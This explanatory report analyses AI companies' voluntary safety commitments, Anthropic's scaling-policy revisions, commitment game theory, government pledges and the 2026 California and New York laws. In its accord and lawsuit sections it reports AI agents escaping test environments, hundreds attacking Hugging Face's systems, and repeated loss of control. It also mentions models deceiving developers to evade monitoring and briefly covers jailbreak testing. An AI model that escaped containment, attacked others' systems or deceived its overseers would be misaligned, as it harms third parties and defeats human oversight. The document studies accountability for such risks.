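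The remaining threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. If a normal year makes training nine times more effective, a year at double speed would make it 81 times more effective. In July 2026, Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools merely made up for a slowdown with other causes. If progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI, and AI brought it back to full speed, Anthropic would not count this doubling. Its reason is sensible, since the threshold is meant to detect progress that keeps accelerating. But the revision resembles Posner and Vermeule's example of a legislature that could get round a ban on bicycles by redefining the word.

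Some revisions have made the policy stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has also had to disclose every redaction in the public version. But in July it also reduced the number of employees guaranteed access to the complete report, from all staff with ordinary clearance to 200.

### The case for dropping the promise

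Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for version 3.0. First, it had expected that crossing a threshold would be a clear signal to governments and other companies, but the tests turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which describes protecting a model against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

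Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, argues more generally that rigid promises about an unfamiliar technology are hard to get right, and that a bad one diverts people from more useful safety work. He does credit the old policy with better defences against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Good defences needed help from many parts of the company. Engineers had to build filters into every product, for instance, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked. Many of these people had other priorities, and the published promise gave them a reason to cooperate.

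Karnofsky thinks this worked because the goal was ambitious but achievable. The next level, however, seemed to require protection against state hackers within about two years, which he thought Anthropic could manage only by pausing, perhaps for years. Staff could try long shots, or make small improvements and hope that the threshold was further away than it looked. The people assessing the models also knew that one conclusion could halt the company's main business. Karnofsky doesn't believe they made unreasonable decisions, but he says he felt the pressure.

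The last point is a strong argument against letting a company judge whether the conditions for acting on its own promise have been met, but a weaker one against the promise itself, because Anthropic could have let outsiders decide. The current policy requires an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions.

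Some early evidence about the softer goals that replaced the promise comes from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which describes a goal the company set in February 2026 and completed in October, almost three months early. The goal was to have an automated system that could find jailbreaks for its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic already had a technical plan when it set the goal, and it judged the result itself. The success is real, but it doesn't show what the company would do about a goal that turned out to be very expensive.

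### The case against

Mowshowitz and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, object that people had relied on the promise. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses to the mast. When somebody complained online that the conditions for a pause were vague, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were "very clear" and pointed to the sentence in bold type. Hubinger has since said he meant only that Anthropic had stated where the lines were, not that it would never move them.

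Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued that Anthropic had used the promise to recruit people who worried about safety, to dismiss its critics, and to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas disagreed about regulation because he thought a promise that worked at one company would be easier to turn into law. But he accepted that Anthropic's text and its employees had made the policy sound much more ironclad than it was, and that this showed poor judgement.

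The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it and was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz thanks the company for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. Both still want Anthropic to face consequences for dropping its promise. If a company can drop a promise without consequences because circumstances have changed, others have little reason to trust its next one, and agreements between companies or with governments become harder to reach. Karnofsky wants people to ask whether the new policy is better than the old one, without presuming that any loosening is bad. He wants revising it to take some effort, but less than version 3.0 did.

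Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy, so it did not break its own rules. But version 1.0 supports the critics. In it, Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be incremental, and it mentioned a substantial loosening only in connection with an extreme emergency. A reader in 2023 had good reason to expect that Anthropic would drop its central promise only in response to something much more dramatic than ambiguous tests and an unhelpful government.

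Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, mainly because this made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else, and they do not expect a published report to cause the same alarm. They became more positive after studying the details. Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and no other company explained its decisions in a structured way or reported so systematically on models it used only internally. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If it wouldn't, the old policy would have led it to invoke the escape clause and argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, whether or not this was true, and they preferred an honest change of policy.

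They still had reservations because Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They thought it could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

### A game with two developers

Anthropic's main argument is that one careful developer cannot make AI safe alone. A simple game shows what is right about this argument and what kind of promise would help. Each of two developers chooses either to restrain itself, by holding back a model until its safeguards are ready, or to race. The numbers are each developer's gains.

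| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A races | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 more by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each.

Suppose A promises to restrain itself whatever B does. If B believes this, it will race, because racing gives it a payoff of 4 and restraint gives it 3. A then gets 0, and would get 1 if it broke its promise. An unconditional promise is therefore fragile, because it gives B no reason to restrain itself and A's managers can see every day what they are losing by keeping it.

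Now suppose A promises to restrain itself only if it can verify that B is doing so, and to race otherwise. B can no longer get 4, only 3 if both restrain themselves or 1 if both race, so it chooses restraint. But B must believe A, because once B has held back, A could race and get 4 instead of 3. The promise therefore holds only if the penalty for breaking it is greater than the 1 A would gain. Mowshowitz's complaint matters most here, because a rival that watched Anthropic drop one promise has reason to doubt the next.

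A penalty above 1 would also make the unconditional promise hold, but A would then get 0 while B raced. No sensible managers would accept that unless B had made the same promise with a similar penalty, in which case both would restrain themselves.

The penalty has to be larger when cheating is hard to detect. Let q be the chance that a cheat is caught and k the penalty for being caught. If the discovery comes too late for the other developer to react, cheating is worth 4 − qk on average. That is less than 3 only when

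k > 1/q.

If the other developer finds out in time to race as well, a cheat who is caught gets 1 − k instead. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − q) + q(1 − k), which is less than 3 when

k > 1/q − 3.

| Chance of being caught | Penalty must exceed, if the rival reacts too late | Penalty must exceed, if the rival reacts in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 7 |
| 25% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | No penalty needed |
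| 100% | 1 | No penalty needed |

If inspection let each developer see promptly what the other was training, they would hardly need penalties. But at present a company can use a new model internally for months before outsiders know much about it, so the top rows are probably more realistic.

If two developers each promise to hold back only after the other does, neither goes first, and each can truthfully say that the other isn't holding back. Conditional promises are even harder to act on with more competitors. If a developer has five rivals and an independent 80% chance of verifying that each is careful, its chance of verifying all five is only about a third.

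Karnofsky doubts that the game describes the real situation. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. If B valued joint restraint at only 0.5, perhaps because it expected to overtake A in an open race, it would prefer racing, which gives it 1. Only a penalty imposed from outside would then change B's mind, whatever A promised. Anthropic writes that its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether their arguments were good enough. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

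### Anthropic's promises about its competitors

Appendix A of the current policy contains promises that depend on what other developers do. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the AI research threshold.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
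- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that kind of argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection. It will delay its own models until it can.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

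Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors resembles the conditional promise in the game. Its promise for when it is ahead is easier to keep, because a company with no close rival loses little by waiting. But a rival, even a careless one, can release Anthropic from that promise by catching up.

Neither promise covers what is probably the most dangerous situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover. If it goes ahead mainly because others are doing so, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. That report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Karnofsky, who wanted few promises of this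 kind, expected these to do little good and little harm.

Anthropic's commitments about when to delay may already apply. A Swedish news article, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of its safety framework in November, just before its shares began trading. According to the article, the company's stock market filing used to warn that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI research, but by 10 November this had been changed to "has met". If so, Anthropic has a highly capable model by its own definition. It would have to delay if it were clearly the only developer with such a model, or if it could show that all its close competitors were careful and better protected. Both conditions require strong evidence about other companies' unreleased models, so Anthropic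 could quite easily conclude that neither is met.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. At the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or an appointee then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's board has to approve changes in advance, which is a somewhat stricter requirement.

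OpenAI's escape clause applies when another developer has created or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts, judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the other developer. This is stricter than the clause in Anthropic's version 2.0, which applied even if a competitor was only about to cross a threshold. However, the requirement to stay more protective adds little if the other developer has hardly any safeguards.

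Google DeepMind took a similar position a year before Anthropic's change. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too, so it didn't need an escape clause. Internal councils oversee the framework, and Google can change it without outside agreement.

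Meta promised in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 to stop developing a model if it posed a "critical" risk that Meta could not reduce. A model counted as critical only if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the catastrophes Meta listed. The word "uniquely" can serve as an escape clause. If a competitor has already released a model with the same ability, Meta's model arguably enables nothing new, and Meta could lower its rating without amending the framework or announcing an exception. Anthropic's 2023 footnote ruled out this argument. Meta, too, can revise its framework without anyone else's consent.

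In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, reported in its AI Safety Index that all four companies had weakened their commitments. The institute collects evidence from published documents and voluntary questionnaires, and outside experts use it to grade the companies. This method is reasonable for comparing what companies have published, but it is much less informative about how they behave. It can also penalize a company for promising a lot, since one that never promised to pause cannot weaken that promise. "Weakened" also covers very different changes. Anthropic removed its central promise, while OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the list of risks its framework tracks.

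The institute has also taken a side in this debate, which is a reason to check its findings against the documents. In November 2026, Techkoll reported, the institute published a statement condemning Anthropic for pursuing AI that can build itself, and its chair, Max Tegmark, was among those who signed. The institute's findings on Anthropic match versions 2.2 and 3.0 of the company's safety framework, which are both still online.

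## Pledges that AI companies made to governments

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because nobody outside the company had a say. AI companies have also made promises to governments, most notably to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) A government can ask a company what it has done to keep a promise, and threaten to legislate if the answer is poor. It can also get rivals to promise the same thing on the same day, which gives each less reason to fear falling behind.

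However, none of these three pledges is an enforceable contract like those in *Winstar*. The governments gave nothing definite in return, and the companies mostly hoped to avoid regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the 2026 accord as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. If companies agree to police themselves in order to avoid regulation, they have less reason to keep their pledges once they stop believing that the government would regulate them.

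A government may do little even when it can see that a company has broken a pledge. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the institute that access. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether it would now push for mandatory commitments, it replied that the new agreements in Seoul spoke for themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute early access to some models later that year.

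### Three texts compared

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 16 companies, in three rounds | 16 companies at first, more later | Six companies and the president |
| Main promises | Test new models, protect them from theft, report on them publicly | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and hold back a model that exceeds them | Set up four layers of controls and audits |
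| How long it lasts | Until regulation covers substantially the same issues | No end date | No end date |
| Who checks | Nobody | Each company explains what part outsiders play, if any | An outside auditor and a board committee |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the first group to sign each of the three pledges. The pledges carry no penalties, but a company that breaks one still takes some risk, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers.

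In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies made eight pledges. They promised to test their systems, keep them secure, report on them publicly, share information about risks, reward outsiders who find flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and study risks to society. The eighth pledge was to build AI that helps with problems such as detecting cancer, which they would almost certainly have done without a pledge.

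The companies wrote that they "intend" these pledges to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". A law need only cover the same issues, however loosely, so a weak law could release companies from stronger promises. The text also does not specify whose regulations count. The EU's AI Act already imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and some American states require them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The White House presumably meant federal law, in which case the pledges are still in force, but a company could argue that the EU or state laws have already ended them.

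The White House also changed which models the pledges covered. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, write that the July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and any others then available. A company that trailed the leaders could have released several new models that the pledges didn't cover. In September, when eight more companies joined, the White House changed the pledges to cover models more powerful than the company's own best one.

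The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains a much stronger promise. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its government "as appropriate". The companies may also change their listed approaches, which include this promise, as the science develops, provided they publicly explain why. On that reading, a company could drop its promise to hold back dangerous models by publishing its reasons, much as Anthropic did in February 2026. The company would arguably still have to manage its risks effectively, but the text does not assign anyone to judge whether it does.

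The 2026 accord has no thresholds and no promise to hold anything back. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
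4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The reference to hacking reflects recent incidents. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases of models getting out of their test environments. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the best-known case, in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents escaped during a test at OpenAI and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

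The accord goes beyond the earlier pledges by adding an outside auditor. But The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the text does not specify what qualifies someone as an auditor, how they should test, or what the board must do about a serious finding. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and does not have to publish the results. The accord gives directors better information than the earlier pledges did but promises the public less, since in 2023 companies pledged to publish a report on every significant new model, including its safety tests.

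### Scoring the 2023 pledges

Wang and colleagues tried to find out whether companies had kept their eight pledges to the Biden administration. They turned the pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the exact wording, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and scored all 16 signatories on each question. As evidence, they accepted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They collected the main documents by hand, used an AI search service to look for others, and reviewed the pages it found. A company got one point for each question where the evidence was sufficient and none otherwise.

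The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of the 30 points) and Apple last with 13% (four points). Apple had signed only in July 2024, five months before the cut-off, and earlier signatories tended to do better. Companies did worst at protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17%. Eleven companies scored nothing on this, and the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) got only about half of the available points.

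A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its pledge. Only one of the eight pledges, the one on public reporting, committed companies to publish what they did, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences against spies secret. Some signatories also hardly develop their own models, so they have few weights to protect. Scoring by disclosure can also be too generous, because a company can describe a practice convincingly but carry it out badly.

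The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* notes that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the forum after the White House published the pledges, one of which was to establish or join such a body. Membership probably earned points directly, because several of the 30 questions are about sharing information with other companies or through a forum. The high scores therefore don't show that members are more careful in general.

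The scores also cannot show whether the pledges changed anything, because many companies would have tested their models and run privacy research without being asked. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what evidence would count as success, and that after a set period, such as six months, companies report what they have done, including what they changed because of the pledge.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

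The Seoul signatories' one publicly checkable promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In March 2025 the research organisation METR counted twelve companies that had published one. Ten were among the sixteen original signatories, though one of these, Elon Musk's xAI, had published only a draft. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined later. METR's list did not include the remaining six original signatories, which were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi.

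Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the weeks before the summit. This timing is better evidence that a pledge had an effect than anything in the scores, because companies acting purely for their own reasons would be unlikely to choose the same few weeks. The six companies that missed the deadline suffered no penalty, and those that met it could write more or less what they liked, including escape clauses.

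### When the government changes

In November 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election, journalists asked all 16 signatories of the 2023 pledges whether they would keep them. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports the answers:

| Answer | Companies |
|---|---|
| Would keep the pledges, or had not changed position | Inflection AI, Nvidia, Scale AI |
| General statement that did not settle the question | Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, Salesforce |
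| Declined to comment | Anthropic, Microsoft |
| No answer reported | Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Google, Meta, Palantir, Stability AI |

OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company would work with the new administration as it had with the old one, and pointed to posts in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulated Trump. IBM used its reply to oppose mandatory outside audits. Companies may have been reluctant to praise Joe Biden's policies to a president who had promised to repeal some of them, but only three of the 16 were willing to publicly reaffirm a promise that was already public.

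Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Wang and colleagues observe that this did not undo the pledges, which were the companies' own. But the change of administration removed a possible informal enforcer. Biden's White House had announced that it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, and Trump's had no interest in doing so. In the departure test's terms, R fell because the audience most likely to complain had left office.

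Experts interviewed by FedScoop disagreed about how much this would matter. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected companies to give safety a lower priority under less federal pressure. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought they were unlikely to stop investing in most of the areas the pledges covered. Within weeks of Trump's inauguration, several companies published the frameworks they had promised in Seoul, which gives some support to Zweifel-Keegan's view. But they had made that promise to other governments as well as the US, and leading developers have since weakened their frameworks.

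Britain, which hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea, also changed government, in July 2024. The government's website now labels the announcement of the summit's results, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, as a publication of the previous Conservative government. The Labour government nevertheless kept the companies' pledges on the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and added more organisations to the list in February 2025, which shows that a new government can easily take over an old pledge it likes.

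Trump's own policy then changed without an election. In June 2026 he ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine the most capable models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the September accord as a move away from this and towards companies policing themselves. The accord is not regulation, so it does not trigger the clause that would end the 2023 pledges. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have signed both the pledges and the accord, so they are apparently still committed to publishing the reports that the accord omits.

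### Six companies that plan to write standards

The accord originally had no deadlines. Its signatories set some on 3 December 2026, when they met members of the administration's AI task force, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it owns. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, which is a weaker promise than the others.

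The dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its promises, at least if it names its auditor. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, which is a slightly odd order. An auditor could use that month to argue for strict standards, but it may worry that arguing too hard would lose it the client.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), so they could become a source of standards for everyone else. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). The signatories wrote that codifying their four layers in law might make sense "over time", and Congress is already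 considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same elements. If legislators want a text to refer to, the six companies may have the only one ready. Its terms and categories could then shape what later drafters write, as a first draft does in a standards committee.

The accord seems to have no voting rule or right of appeal like ISO's, and no public consultation. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon, who were at the White House meeting, did not sign it. Yet the text describes the responsibilities of every company that trains and deploys frontier models. Crowell & Moring point out that far more companies deploy such models than train them, and it is unclear whether the deployers will follow rules that six other companies wrote.

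Competition law limits what the six companies can agree on. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat an agreement to delay more capable models as competitors agreeing to restrict output, and that existing legal protections for joint research cover only part of the risk. Agreeing on a shared method for testing whether a model can break into a network is probably much safer legally than agreeing not to release any model that fails the test. The companies may therefore find it easiest to agree on measurements and let each firm decide how to act on the results.

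The accord also seems to have no procedure for changing its terms, admitting new members or leaving. Its signatories promised to carry out the controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required of companies", so a new law would not end their commitment, though it would end the 2023 pledges. But a later chief executive who wanted to leave could presumably announce it. It would be easier for a company to stay in and do less, because the audit reports can remain private. It is also unclear how the six will settle disagreements about their standards. If they all have to agree, any one of them can keep an outdated standard in place, and if a majority can decide, the companies that lose the vote can ignore the result.

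## Laws that hold developers to what they have published

A company can break consumer law by misleading people about whether it keeps its public promises. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The EU also limits what a framework may leave out.

### When a broken promise is deception

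The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which made N-Data offer the thousand-dollar licence again, can act against any business that deceives consumers. It must show that the company said or left out something likely to mislead people acting reasonably, and that this was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or how they used it. It doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive.

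If a developer's website claims that outside experts test every model before release, and the company skips the tests for one model, the claim is a plain misstatement about a product. The FTC would have a harder case if the promise appeared only in a technical document about biological weapons, because the company could argue that no ordinary customer had chosen its chatbot because of it.

The FTC's usual remedy is an order that forbids the company to repeat the deception and may require regular outside assessments. These orders are often agreed in a settlement and last 20 years. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of the order. An order constrains later managers far more than the original promise did, because they cannot amend it on their own.

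The FTC would find it hard to use deception law to hold a company to a promise once the company has openly withdrawn it. If Anthropic meant to keep its 2023 promise to pause, and publicly withdrew it in February 2026, it misled nobody on either date. The FTC would have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, was breaking it before the withdrawal, or let people keep relying on it afterwards.

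People are better protected against a change in a company's policy if they have already given it something, such as personal information. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, promised not to rent out its customers' personal information. It did so anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this and applied the new policy to information it had collected under the old one. The FTC treated the retroactive change as an unfair practice, and the company settled in 2004. A business customer that paid an AI company for a year's service because of a promised safeguard might have a similar complaint, but most of the people whom a dangerous model could harm have bought nothing from its developer.

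### Investigations and lawsuits in 2026

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It is looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in mid-October the agency subpoenaed both companies for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that officials want to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. When the investigation became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

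States have similar laws and have moved faster. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October, mostly over the safety of ChatGPT for children and other vulnerable users. They want penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over incidents that included the July attack on Hugging Face. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, neither under the state's new AI law. In the complaint, the state calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was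 singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalty would be $400,000, a negligible sum for them. It could be much larger if the court instead counted each misled user as a violation.

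An order to change how OpenAI works would matter more. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor interviewed in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), thinks a judge could require better monitoring of agents and other safeguards. He also thinks the exchange of evidence before a trial could produce a fuller account of what happened, though Myrow notes that a settlement might prevent this.

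### California's SB 53

Deception law applies to whatever a company chooses to say. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) obliges the largest developers to say something, and then holds them to it:

1. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large one also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.
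2. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics. They include risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, protection against theft and the risks of using a model internally.
3. It must comply with that framework.
4. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.
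5. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

The California Legislature set the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Employees who assess or manage these risks may report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for doing so.

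The second duty only requires the company to describe its approach, so a developer could satisfy the requirement on outside assessment by writing that it uses outside testers when it considers them helpful. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to meet objections, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) accepts that the law provides transparency but argues that transparency is not enough.

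The fourth duty is looser than Anthropic's own rule, which is to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. SB 53 lets a company change its framework first and tell the public up to 30 days later. The law also doesn't define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the company is the first to judge whether it has to explain a change.

A company may also choose which of its documents the law covers. Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties. Anthropic could therefore drop a promise from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy without changing the text that SB 53 requires it to follow. The ban on false statements would still apply to both documents, so the attorney general could sue if Anthropic claimed in either one to have a safeguard against catastrophic risk that it knew it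 had switched off.

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities as High. It denied any violation, saying the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that its wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law, and by early December it had brought no publicly reported case under SB 53.

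A court could settle a dispute like this, which is an improvement on a purely voluntary promise, whose meaning the company decides. But the company can clarify the text in its own favour before the next release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 sets a very low floor, because a company only has to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", describe it honestly and change it as needed.

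SB 53's other duties might not have helped Bonta much with Hugging Face. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but the law sets thresholds for what counts, which older consumer law does not. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its own developer to get round monitoring can also count, if it materially increases catastrophic risk. Unless someone was hurt, the attack on Hugging Face could qualify only as this kind of deception, if at all.

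### New York's RAISE Act

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 forbade large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a duty that companies could not have edited themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the final version, signed on 27 March 2026, does not include the ban. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the final version as closely tracking California's law in many respects.

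New York's amended RAISE Act, like California's law, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and to publish a justification when they change it materially, according to Davis Polk. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Whatever the penalty, a company can still comply with the requirement to follow its framework by rewriting the framework before it changes its conduct.

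New York's RAISE Act gives a new state office the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). California has no equivalent. Its legislators removed a similar but narrower power, which would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. New York's office might be able to define a material change, or require more detail about how a company tests its models, without waiting for the legislature. Much will depend on how far the courts think this power extends.

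### Can the federal government override the states?

SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with a federal law that Congress intended to prevail, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The contract exception has attracted less notice, but an agency can sign a contract much faster than Congress can pass a law.

President Trump tried to restrain the states with an executive order in December 2025. He created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court (Frazier, 2025, *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*). He also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the effort had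 stalled in the courts by June 2026. Bonta's office has opposed each federal attempt to block state regulation.

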